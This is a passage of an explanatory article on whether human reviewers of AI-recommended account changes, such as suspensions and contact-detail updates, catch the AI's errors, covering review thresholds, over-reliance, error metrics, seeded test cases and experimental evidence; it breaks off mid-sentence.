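# Human review of AI-recommended account changes: does it catch errors?

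## What is a review step for AI-recommended account changes, and what should it catch?

Platforms, banks and online shops constantly suspend and restore customers' accounts, pay refunds, reset passwords and update phone numbers. AI systems now propose many of these account changes and carry out some on their own. In a review step, a reviewer employed or contracted by the company looks at the AI's recommendation and accepts or rejects it.

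Companies and lawmakers can want a person to review AI-recommended account changes for several reasons. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) lists six, drawn from Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price. The person may correct the system's errors, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, carry the blame, link the system to its users, or keep a job. A reviewer who approves every suspension without reading it still gives the company someone to blame, so a review step can serve some of these purposes without catching any mistakes. For correcting errors, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say the person should follow the AI recommendation if it is correct and override it otherwise.

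### From score to appeal

Suppose a woman sells second-hand phones through a social media account. She is honest, but like many scammers, she posts dozens of near-identical listings with payment links. The platform runs a model that gives each account a score between 0 and 1, representing the model's confidence that the account is a scam. Her account scores 0.91.

A model's score affects an account only when a separate system acts on it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the company's usual process, in which one model makes the prediction and another system determines whether to delete the content, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. The second system commonly uses thresholds. The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a platform that automatically removes posts scoring over 0.99 on a hate speech model and queues those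 between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. If the platform applied the same thresholds to accounts, the phone seller's case would go to the review queue. With a score of 0.995, she would have lost her account without human review, and with a score of 0.6, the platform would have taken no action.

Raising the threshold means the platform acts against fewer innocent users but misses more offenders. According to TSPA, platforms may set thresholds based on the rate of false alarms they will tolerate, the number of cases their reviewers can handle, or the context in which the model is used. Platforms also change their thresholds. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

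A review band such as 0.80 to 0.99 rests on assumptions about the harm of each error relative to the cost of a review. Suppose the score *s* is the true probability that the account is a scam, *W* is the harm of a wrongful suspension, *M* is the harm of leaving a real scammer alone, and *r* is the cost of one review. The expected loss is then (1 − *s*)*W* for automatic suspension, *sM* for doing nothing, and *r* for review by someone who never errs. Review has the lowest expected loss when *s* lies between *r*/*M* and 1 − *r*/*W*. An upper threshold of 0.99 therefore suits a company that puts the harm of a wrongful suspension at 100 times the cost of a review. If the reviewer approves every recommendation, the expected loss from review rises to *r* + (1 − *s*)*W*, which is always more than that of automatic suspension, because the company pays for the review and still wrongly suspends accounts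 such as the phone seller's.

On the same assumption, between 1 and 20 of every 100 accounts in the queue are innocent. Real scores rarely match actual probabilities this closely. TSPA warns that models for spam, hate speech and misinformation lose accuracy as the content changes, so a score of 0.91 may mean something different next year.

Many suspensions also depend on an account's history, not just one score. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes two ways a user can lose an account in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta can disable an account for a single violation if it is serious enough, such as a credible death threat. Otherwise, violations may earn strikes, which expire after a year, and Meta disables the account once the strikes reach a set number. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025), the company may also act on signals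 such as liking violating content or belonging to a group it has removed. An account can therefore reach the review queue because of several earlier automated decisions about posts, and a reviewer who checks only the latest post leaves the other decisions unexamined.

Software also arranges the queue. TSPA's *Uses of Automated Systems* describes tools that group similar cases, send each one to a reviewer with the right language or expertise, and put likely and severe violations first. Meta says it prioritizes posts by severity, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. This order makes sense for stopping harm quickly, but it is poor for finding the AI's mistakes because, other things being equal, the cases the model is least sure about wait longest.

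When the phone seller's turn comes, the reviewer opens the seller's case file, which holds everything the company shows the reviewer about the case: the recommendation, any reasons for it, the content and the account's history. Case files can contain little information. The Oversight Board notes that when users report an account to Meta, the company assesses the account's profile picture, name and strike history and a limited number of recent posts. Such a file would show the seller's repetitive listings but not the delivery receipts that prove she ships the phones.

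If the reviewer accepts a recommendation to suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to give the user a clear statement of reasons by the time the suspension begins (Council of the EU, 2022). The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means and how to contest it. Meta shows suspended users a message when they try to log in, and tells them whether they can request another review.

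### Before the action, after it, or on appeal

The phone seller's case had an approval step, so the suspension could not go ahead until a person agreed. Only an approval step can stop a wrongful suspension before it happens. But it also causes delay, and a real scammer with the same score would have kept taking money until someone reviewed the case. This is a reason to reserve approval for doubtful scores and for accounts where a mistake would do unusual damage. TSPA's *Common Automation Models* describes lists of news outlets, public figures and large brands whose accounts can get a higher standard of review before any penalty.

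In other systems, a person reviews the change only after it takes effect, if at all. Meta reported in *How technology detects violations* (2023) that it removed millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically. A later review cannot give users back the days they lost, but it can shorten a suspension and expose a recurring fault. In March 2021, Twitter users discovered a bug that suspended people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis", which TSPA cites as an example of how far one automated mistake can spread. A reviewer who saw only one such case might think it was an oddity, but a reviewer who checked a few hundred of that day's suspensions at random would be far more likely to see the pattern.

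Griffin and Stallman want more of this kind of work. They would have policy experts examine statistically representative samples of decisions and use the results to improve the system, instead of hurriedly reviewing every case. But most wrongly suspended users fall outside the sample, so sampling helps them only if the company reverses every decision with the same fault.

An appeal is useful because the user starts it and can add information the case file lacked. The phone seller, for example, can send her receipts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, therefore recommends that users be able to supply context and that human moderators decide appeals promptly. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate suspensions only with high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. But an appeal comes after the harm has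 begun, and it helps only people who know they can complain and take the trouble to do so. It also has a deadline. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that Meta's users have 180 days, after which they cannot get another review.

European law requires platforms, other than small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They must decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It is debatable whether a person must therefore read every complaint. Griffin and Stallman think not, because the wording refers to supervision and the law's preamble makes complaint-handling "systems", rather than each complaint, subject to human review. But they suggest that users who could lose all access to a platform should generally be able to reach a human representative and have a real exchange with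 that person, except perhaps in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. Similarly, Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, even as it moves towards AI-first enforcement. A European user who loses the appeal can still go to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

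### Wrongful bans and wrongful handovers

In customer service, AI recommendations often favour the user. Meta (2026) announced a support assistant that can itself reset passwords and update profile settings, typically responding in under five seconds. Other companies may have a reviewer check such a request first. For example, someone claiming to be the phone seller might write that she has lost her phone and ask for a new email address on the account, and the AI system might recommend granting the change. If the writer is an impostor and the reviewer approves the change, the company has given a stranger control of the account.

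A reviewer should catch both actions against innocent users and changes granted to the wrong person, but the damage from these two errors develops differently. After a wrongful suspension, the company still holds the account, its contents and the owner's contact details, and can restore everything once it recognises the mistake. A suspended seller does not get back her lost sales, and a missed appeal deadline can make the loss permanent, but nobody has been working against her in the meantime.

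A stranger who gets into an account starts exploiting it at once. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied how people, rather than automated programs, hijack online accounts. According to SecurityWeek's report on the study, hijackers spent more than 20 minutes inside an account they wanted to exploit, often changing the password, looking for bank details and trying to defraud new victims. The researchers' slides show that hijackers' tactics shifted over time from locking the owner out, by changing the password and recovery options and deleting mail, towards hiding, with rules that quietly forward the owner's messages. An owner who can still log in may not know there is anything to appeal.

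A wrongly granted change also makes the account harder to recover, because it replaces the contact details used for recovery. The most reliable recovery method in that study was a text message, which worked 81% of the time for users who had given a phone number; a second email address worked 75% of the time. These figures are old, but recovery still depends on the contact details on file (Instagram users lost accounts to hijackers in 2026). Even a full recovery does not retrieve copied messages or money that the victim's friends have sent.

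The American standards body NIST designs its account recovery rules around this danger. A company must send a code to any new recovery address, unless it already checked the address when it established the user's identity, and must notify the owner independently when someone recovers the account. The code shows a reviewer only that the person asking controls the new address, which a thief would too. NIST's guidelines also conclude that failing to cancel a stolen password or login device usually has worse consequences than cancelling a good one in error. The same reasoning favours holding back a doubtful change of contact details, even though it will delay some genuine owners who have lost their phones.

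Wrongful handovers can also be hard to spot. Meta gives the example of an account where someone suddenly logged in from a new location, changed the password and then changed the profile. The company says each step looks harmless on its own to a human reviewer, but its AI recognised the combination as a takeover. A reviewer who gets one request at a time may never see all three steps.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

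Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI recommendation that one would have rejected on one's own. To identify it, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme of this kind, which it takes from Schemmer and colleagues. Applied to a reviewer who would at first have left an account open, and who then learns that the AI system recommends suspension, it gives four outcomes:

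| The account belongs to | Reviewer's final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An honest user | Suspend | Over-reliance |
| An honest user | Leave open | Correct self-reliance |
| A scammer | Suspend | Correct reliance on the AI |
| A scammer | Leave open | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |

The scheme leaves out cases in which the reviewer and the AI system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Some of those shared judgements are wrong, and an honest user still loses her account. The cause may be a case file with too little information or an unclear rule, in which case urging the reviewer to think more independently would not help.

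Many researchers use a looser definition of over-reliance, which counts every acceptance of incorrect advice. Others count only a switch from a correct decision to an incorrect one. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) found both definitions in the literature. The looser one is the practical choice for a review queue where reviewers see the recommendation first, because they have made no earlier judgement to compare. But it also attributes to the AI's influence some mistakes that reviewers would have made alone.

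Older research on cockpits and control rooms describes automation bias, a tendency to defer to the machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat it as one cause of over-reliance. They connect under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, with algorithm aversion, in which people regard a system's advice as inferior and set it aside. Under-reliance also harms accounts, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would stop all the wrong ones but leave every scammer in the queue active and every locked-out owner waiting.

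## How can one tell whether reviewers catch errors?

A measure of human review has to count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers approve and the correct ones they reject. Let *p* be the share of AI recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject.

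If a company simply carried out every recommendation, its error rate would be *p*. With review, some errors remain because reviewers accept wrong recommendations, which happens in *p*(1 − *c*) of all cases. Reviewers also create new errors by rejecting correct recommendations, in (1 − *p*)*f* of all cases. The error rate after review is therefore

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p* only when *pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means that reviewers remove more errors than they add.

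### How review can add errors

In an invented example, an AI system recommends 10,000 suspensions, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%. They stop 200 of the 500 wrongful suspensions, but they also block 190 of the 9,500 correct ones, leaving those scammers active. Total errors fall only from 500 to 490. If the model improves until 2% of its recommendations are wrong, the same reviewers raise the number of errors from 200 to 316.

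| Wrong recommendations | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 | 94.2% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 | 96.1% |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 | 97.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 | 97.6% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but when the model is more accurate, they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. The condition is equivalent to *c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The catch rate must therefore be more than 19 times the false override rate when 5% of recommendations are wrong, and more than 99 times when 1% are wrong. In the example, it is 20 times. To remain useful as the model improves, these reviewers would have to become more reluctant to override it without missing many more of its errors.

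*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made an AI system's decisions worse. In a task very different from reviewing account changes, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They received advice from a model that was right in 75% of the cases the researchers chose. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, they removed an error in 9.7% of all cases and added one in 20.8%. Their final decisions were right about 64% of the time, so the model would have done better alone. Their catch rate was close to the one in the invented example, but their false override rate was about 14 times as high.

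Reviewers who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones reject both at the same rate, so *c* equals *f* and review reduces errors only if more than half of the recommendations are wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that such a reviewer cannot be expected to improve on any AI system that is right more than half the time.

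### When a wrongful ban costs more than a missed scammer

Counting errors treats a wrongly suspended seller and an overlooked scammer as equally bad. Using the earlier symbols, with *W* for the harm of a wrongful suspension, *M* for the harm of leaving a scammer alone and *r* for the cost of one review, review is worthwhile when

*pcW* > (1 − *p*)*fM* + *r*

In the 2% row of the table, review spares 80 honest users from wrongful suspension but leaves 196 scammers active. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, this is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a missed scammer. A company may reasonably think it does, especially where people earn their living through their accounts.

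The cost of the reviews can still determine whether they are worthwhile. If reviewers never err, the review band of 0.80 to 0.99 discussed earlier implies that *W* is 100 times *r* and *M* is 1.25 times *r*. With the reviewers in the example, review is still worthwhile at those values when 5% of recommendations are wrong. When 2% are wrong, it is worthwhile only if *W* is at least 128 times *r*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) contains a similar calculation for checking drafts of financial figures. If a full check takes 27 minutes and finds every error, and an escaped error wastes 10 hours, checking every draft is worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If a full check found only 40% of errors, the threshold would be about 11%.

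*W* also averages over very different users. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* contrasts a ban on someone who has been inactive for years with a ban on a major company that uses the platform every day. The calculation would be the same for a change of contact details, except that *W* would be the harm of giving an account to a thief and *M* the harm of turning away its real owner.

### The approval rate

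Companies can easily calculate the approval rate from their logs, but it does not show how many errors reviewers catch. In the first example, reviewers reject 390 recommendations, 200 wrong and 190 correct, so their approval rate is 96.1%. A second team with the same approval rate might reject 390 correct recommendations, which catches no errors and raises their number from 500 to 890. A third team might reject 390 wrong recommendations, which catches 78% of the errors and leaves 110. For an AI system with 95% accuracy and an approval rate of 96.1%, the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues gives a final accuracy anywhere between 91.1% and 98.9%.

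Extreme approval rates are more informative if the company has some idea of *p*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers accept 99%, they reject only 100, so they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If they accept fewer than 90%, they reject more than 1,000, of which at most 500 are wrong, so they add more errors than they remove. A low approval rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often people follow an AI system from how well they distinguish one case from another.

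Overall accuracy is not a much better measure. In the first example, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. But Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the share of correct predictions is unsuitable when one answer is far more common than the other. Accuracy can even rise while reviewers catch fewer errors. In the used-car experiment, people who saw the most detailed advice were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the recommendation. But they rejected 35% of the wrong advice, compared with 44%, a difference that may be due to chance. They did better mainly because they agreed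 more often with a model that was usually right.

A company also can't judge whether reviewers catch errors by how careful they feel or look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an AI coding agent, distinguishes perceived oversight (how thorough people said they were), behavioural oversight (whether they looked for further evidence) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted). A log showing that a reviewer opened the account history and spent three minutes on it is evidence only of behavioural oversight.

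### The overturn rate

The overturn rate on appeal seems closer to what a company wants to know, because each reversal means someone has looked at the case again and found fault with the first decision, but the rate also depends on which users appeal. In the first example, 300 honest users and 9,310 scammers are suspended after review, so about 3% of the suspensions are wrong. Suppose 60% of the honest users and 10% of the scammers appeal, and the person deciding the appeals never errs. Then 180 of 1,111 appealed suspensions are reversed, or 16%. If only 2% of the scammers appeal, the overturn rate is 49%, although the original reviewers made the same decisions.

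The person deciding the appeals can also make mistakes, and these can raise the overturn rate. If 10% of the scammers appeal, and this person restores 70% of the honest appellants but also 10% of the dishonest ones, the overturn rate rises from 16% to 20%. Of the 219 reversals, 93 restore a scammer's account.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that some wrongly suspended users never appeal because they fear it will count against them. The 190 scammers whom reviewers took no action against will not complain either, and an impostor who has obtained someone else's account has good reason not to report the error. A successful appeal does not necessarily mean that the first reviewer was careless, since it may rest on evidence missing from the case file.

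Published overturn rates depend heavily on who appeals and who decides. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a rate of about 30% for complaints to platforms in the EU, while Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. Appeals can still point to possible errors with little extra work. TSPA notes that companies have to decide them anyway and that users tend to appeal about the issues they care about most.

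### Seeded cases

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to put seeded cases, whose right answers are known, in the queue. The company attaches a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, then counts how many of each the reviewers reject. It must intercept these decisions before they affect a real account. TSPA calls a version of this "reverse quality sampling". ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

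Seeded cases must look like ordinary ones, because reviewers who recognise a test will probably take more care over it. This is difficult when reviewers examine a user's history or when an old case concerns a danger that has passed. TSPA also warns that older examples may not resemble what reviewers now face. If the company chooses blatant errors, the test will overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary cases.

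*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI systems doing research and development, proposes planting flaws throughout the systems' activity and counting those that neither AI monitors nor people find. To test account changes this way, the company would insert cases with known errors before the software decides which cases need review. A test confined to the review queue would miss every wrongful suspension that the company carried out automatically.

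Small tests give imprecise answers. With 100 seeded errors and a catch rate of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points. Halving the margin takes 400 seeded errors. Measuring the false override rate takes an even larger test, because small differences in it affect many cases. If the rate is 2%, a test with 1,000 correct recommendations has a margin of about ±0.9 points. In the first example, this means reviewers could be blocking anywhere from about 110 to about 270 correct suspensions. Since they catch 200 errors, the company still would not know whether review helped or hurt.

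### Blind re-review

A company can also measure errors in real cases by having a second reviewer decide a random sample of them again. TSPA describes such samples as the simplest way to get statistically rigorous data on decisions. The second reviewer should not see the AI recommendation or the first decision, because otherwise a wrong recommendation could mislead both reviewers.

The sample needs to include approvals, because they contain the missed errors. In the first example, the company could check all 390 rejections and a random 1,000 of the 9,610 approvals. It would expect to find that 200 of the rejections were deserved and about 31 of the sampled approvals were wrongful suspensions. Allowing for chance, that implies between about 200 and 400 missed errors across all approvals, and a catch rate between 33% and 50%. This takes 1,390 re-reviews, far more than 100 seeded errors, but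 the cases are real and current.

The second reviewer's mistakes matter a great deal when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly faulted 2% of the sound approvals would report about 19 false errors alongside the 31 real ones. The company should therefore have an expert settle the disagreements before counting them. The two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong if they see the same incomplete case file.

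### Random assignment

A company can also send a random half of the AI's recommendations to reviewers and carry out the other half without review. Both halves should contain about the same share of honest users, so a clear difference in later fraud losses or complaints would be due to the review. But the test withholds review from half of the honest users, which is hard to justify for changes that do serious or lasting damage.

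A suspended account gives no further evidence about whether its owner would have cheated anyone, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that two ways of deciding can sometimes still be compared using the outcomes of the people left free. In the first example, reviewers leave 390 accounts open. If the company watches them and finds that 200 are honest and 190 are scams, it learns that review removed 200 errors and added 190. It still can't tell that another 300 honest users remain suspended, so it doesn't know the catch rate.

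Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either release without a deposit or cash bail. A judge made every decision but saw the recommendation only in a random subset of cases. Seeing it made the judge agree with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often and did not change the rate of wrong decisions. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail more often when it was unnecessary. However, bail decisions are very different from account changes.

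Random assignment can also show how much over-reliance contributes to a low catch rate. A company could give the same seeded cases to two random groups of reviewers and show the wrong recommendation to only one group. If the group without it got 70% of the cases right and the other only 40%, the recommendation would account for the 30-point difference. The before-and-after scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* identifies individual cases of over-reliance, but it requires an extra decision for each case.

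### When experts disagree

Most of these methods assume that someone knows the right answer. A person asking for a password reset either owns the account or does not, even if the evidence is poor. But experienced people disagree about whether a post is hateful enough to earn a strike, because that depends partly on judgement. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports two audits in which Reddit moderators judged comments, not accounts. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of the comments in one audit and 23% in the other, and their judgements differed from what had happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time, respectively. With that much disagreement, a company cannot tell whether 2% or 5% of its AI recommendations are wrong, because the answer depends on which expert it asks.

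Pinterest has its most highly trained specialists label a set of examples, which it then uses as the answer key for both its reviewers and its AI models. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and distinguishes reliability (agreement among reviewers) from correctness (agreement with the key). Reviewers who agree with each other but not with the key have probably all misunderstood the same rule. On adult content, the majority decision of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer's, which is a reason not to leave a re-review to one person.

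Raw agreement between reviewers is misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Two reviewers who each accepted 96.1% of recommendations at random would agree 92.5% of the time. Pinterest therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which is (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would be zero for those two reviewers.

An answer key also goes out of date when the rules change. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the set under the new rules, and the company judges everyone against the new labels. A company that kept the old answers to its seeded cases would mark reviewers down for applying the new rule correctly. The Digital Services Act does not settle whose judgement should count. Wei and colleagues note that it does not specify the right answers against which platforms must measure accuracy. Two platforms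 could therefore report the same accuracy while using answer keys that disagree.

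## Do reviewers correct the AI or go along with it?

In studies that measured this, people who checked an AI system's suggestions caught anywhere from under a third to over four fifths of its errors. The evidence comes from people who monitored simulated flights, checked figures in company reports, judged used-car prices or decided which allegations of child neglect to investigate. None of it concerns account changes.

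Some studies don't include people who worked without the AI, so a low catch rate in those studies may partly reflect mistakes that people would have made anyway.

### Simulated flights

The early experiments on over-reliance dealt with cockpit automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka describes one such experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students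 that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups faced the same events, so the difference is good evidence that people stopped watching for themselves. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, so they caught 35%. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

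Researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. On a platform, reviewers would make an omission error if they never looked for a scammer because the model gave the account a low score, and a commission error if they approved the suspension of an honest seller.

Even so, the aid improved the students' performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. But the aid alone was right about 88 events, so the students added almost nothing. They responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events it got wrong, but incorrectly to 5.0 of the events it got right. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring.

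In a second experiment, Skitka tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, though this person also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. Students whose training described over-reliance and how to avoid it did better, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed unannounced events as often as everyone else.

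### Checking figures and labels

Checking written suggestions one after another is closer to a reviewer's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people who do small paid tasks online ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers attributed to an AI system, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

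Participants caught 82% of errors where two digits were confused or a number was made up, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the task's rules, even though the rules were on the screen. In one table, recognising that the suggestion was correct required technical knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. By analogy, a reviewer may easily notice that a case file cites the wrong account but miss that the seller's repetitive listings do not meet the platform's definition of spam.

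Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but no different once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A company that asks reviewers to justify every rejection, but lets them approve with one click, might also see fewer rejections of both wrong and correct recommendations. As the previous section showed, whether this helps the company depends on how many of the AI's recommendations are wrong.

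Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

Some of the 69% who missed the rule-based errors would surely have misread the rules on their own, but the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many.

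*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community discussions, and had some of them work without AI suggestions. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had proposed. When people could see GPT-4's proposals, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of quotes given one rare label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 without suggestions to 19 with them.

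The participants do not seem to have been careless. Those with suggestions spent at least as much time on each quote as the others and failed simple comprehension questions no more often. They also felt more confident. A company therefore could not have detected the change by timing its reviewers or asking them how sure they were.

This task has no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows that suggestions change people's judgements, not that they make them worse. The same would be true for reviewers deciding whether a post is hateful enough to earn a strike. Schroeder and colleagues also used the resulting labels to evaluate GPT-4. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.47 against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Blind re-review avoids inflating the score in this way.

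### Smaller effects among trained people

Researchers have often found that AI advice misleads trained people only occasionally. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, AI advice improved participants' performance overall, but about 7% of cases showed automation bias in its purest form, meaning errors they would probably not have made without the AI. This figure leaves out errors they might have made anyway, so it does not mean that they caught 93% of the AI's errors.

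BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the mistakes made with AI to automation bias. If that is right, over-reliance on the AI caused errors in fewer than 2% of decisions, and the AI prevented far more errors than it caused. But the same clinicians might have diagnosed those cases correctly if they had worked alone.

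*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more willing to follow correct advice. Training and experience may have made the cadets more resistant to bad advice without making them better at using good advice.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

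There is also evidence from real work that staff can notice when a system has gone wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate allegations of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county introduced a statistical tool that gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the riskiest cases also carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave those cases uninvestigated.

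The county later discovered a fault that had fed the tool wrong values, often zeros, for some of its inputs, so screeners had seen some scores that were too low and others that were too high. The researchers recalculated the scores and looked at how screeners had handled the affected cases.

Screeners often spotted scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. The social workers who visited these families then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest. So the screeners had apparently recognised a real risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

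Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They had to ask a supervisor to override the mandatory label, but they were still more likely to override it when it was wrong. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases where the tool wrongly applied the label, compared with 34% of all cases with the label. But they went along with the other 57% of wrong labels, and there was little sign that they discounted inflated scores below the highest band. This is less encouraging for account reviews, because preventing a wrongful suspension requires the reviewer to recognise that a high score is too high.

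The 43% is also only a rough equivalent of a catch rate, because a miscalculated score is not quite the same as a wrong recommendation. A family whose score should have been 15 may still need a visit because of what the caller said, and a screener may have good reasons to leave a correctly labelled case alone.

The screeners took some account of the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards.

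### Advice that matches a first impression

People may also accept or reject advice depending on whether it fits what they already believe. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), researchers tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and did not follow the system blindly.

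A reviewer who checks only the AI recommendations that seem surprising will catch an error if the recommendation looks wrong at first sight. But the phone seller's listings would look suspicious to a person too, so this reviewer would approve her suspension without looking further.

Prejudice can also affect whether people accept a prediction. In experiments on selective adherence, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no general tendency to defer to the prediction, but they were more inclined to accept one of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. If reviewers of account changes behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of wrongful suspensions in some groups of users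 than in others, and a single catch rate for the whole queue will hide the difference.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help.

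To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

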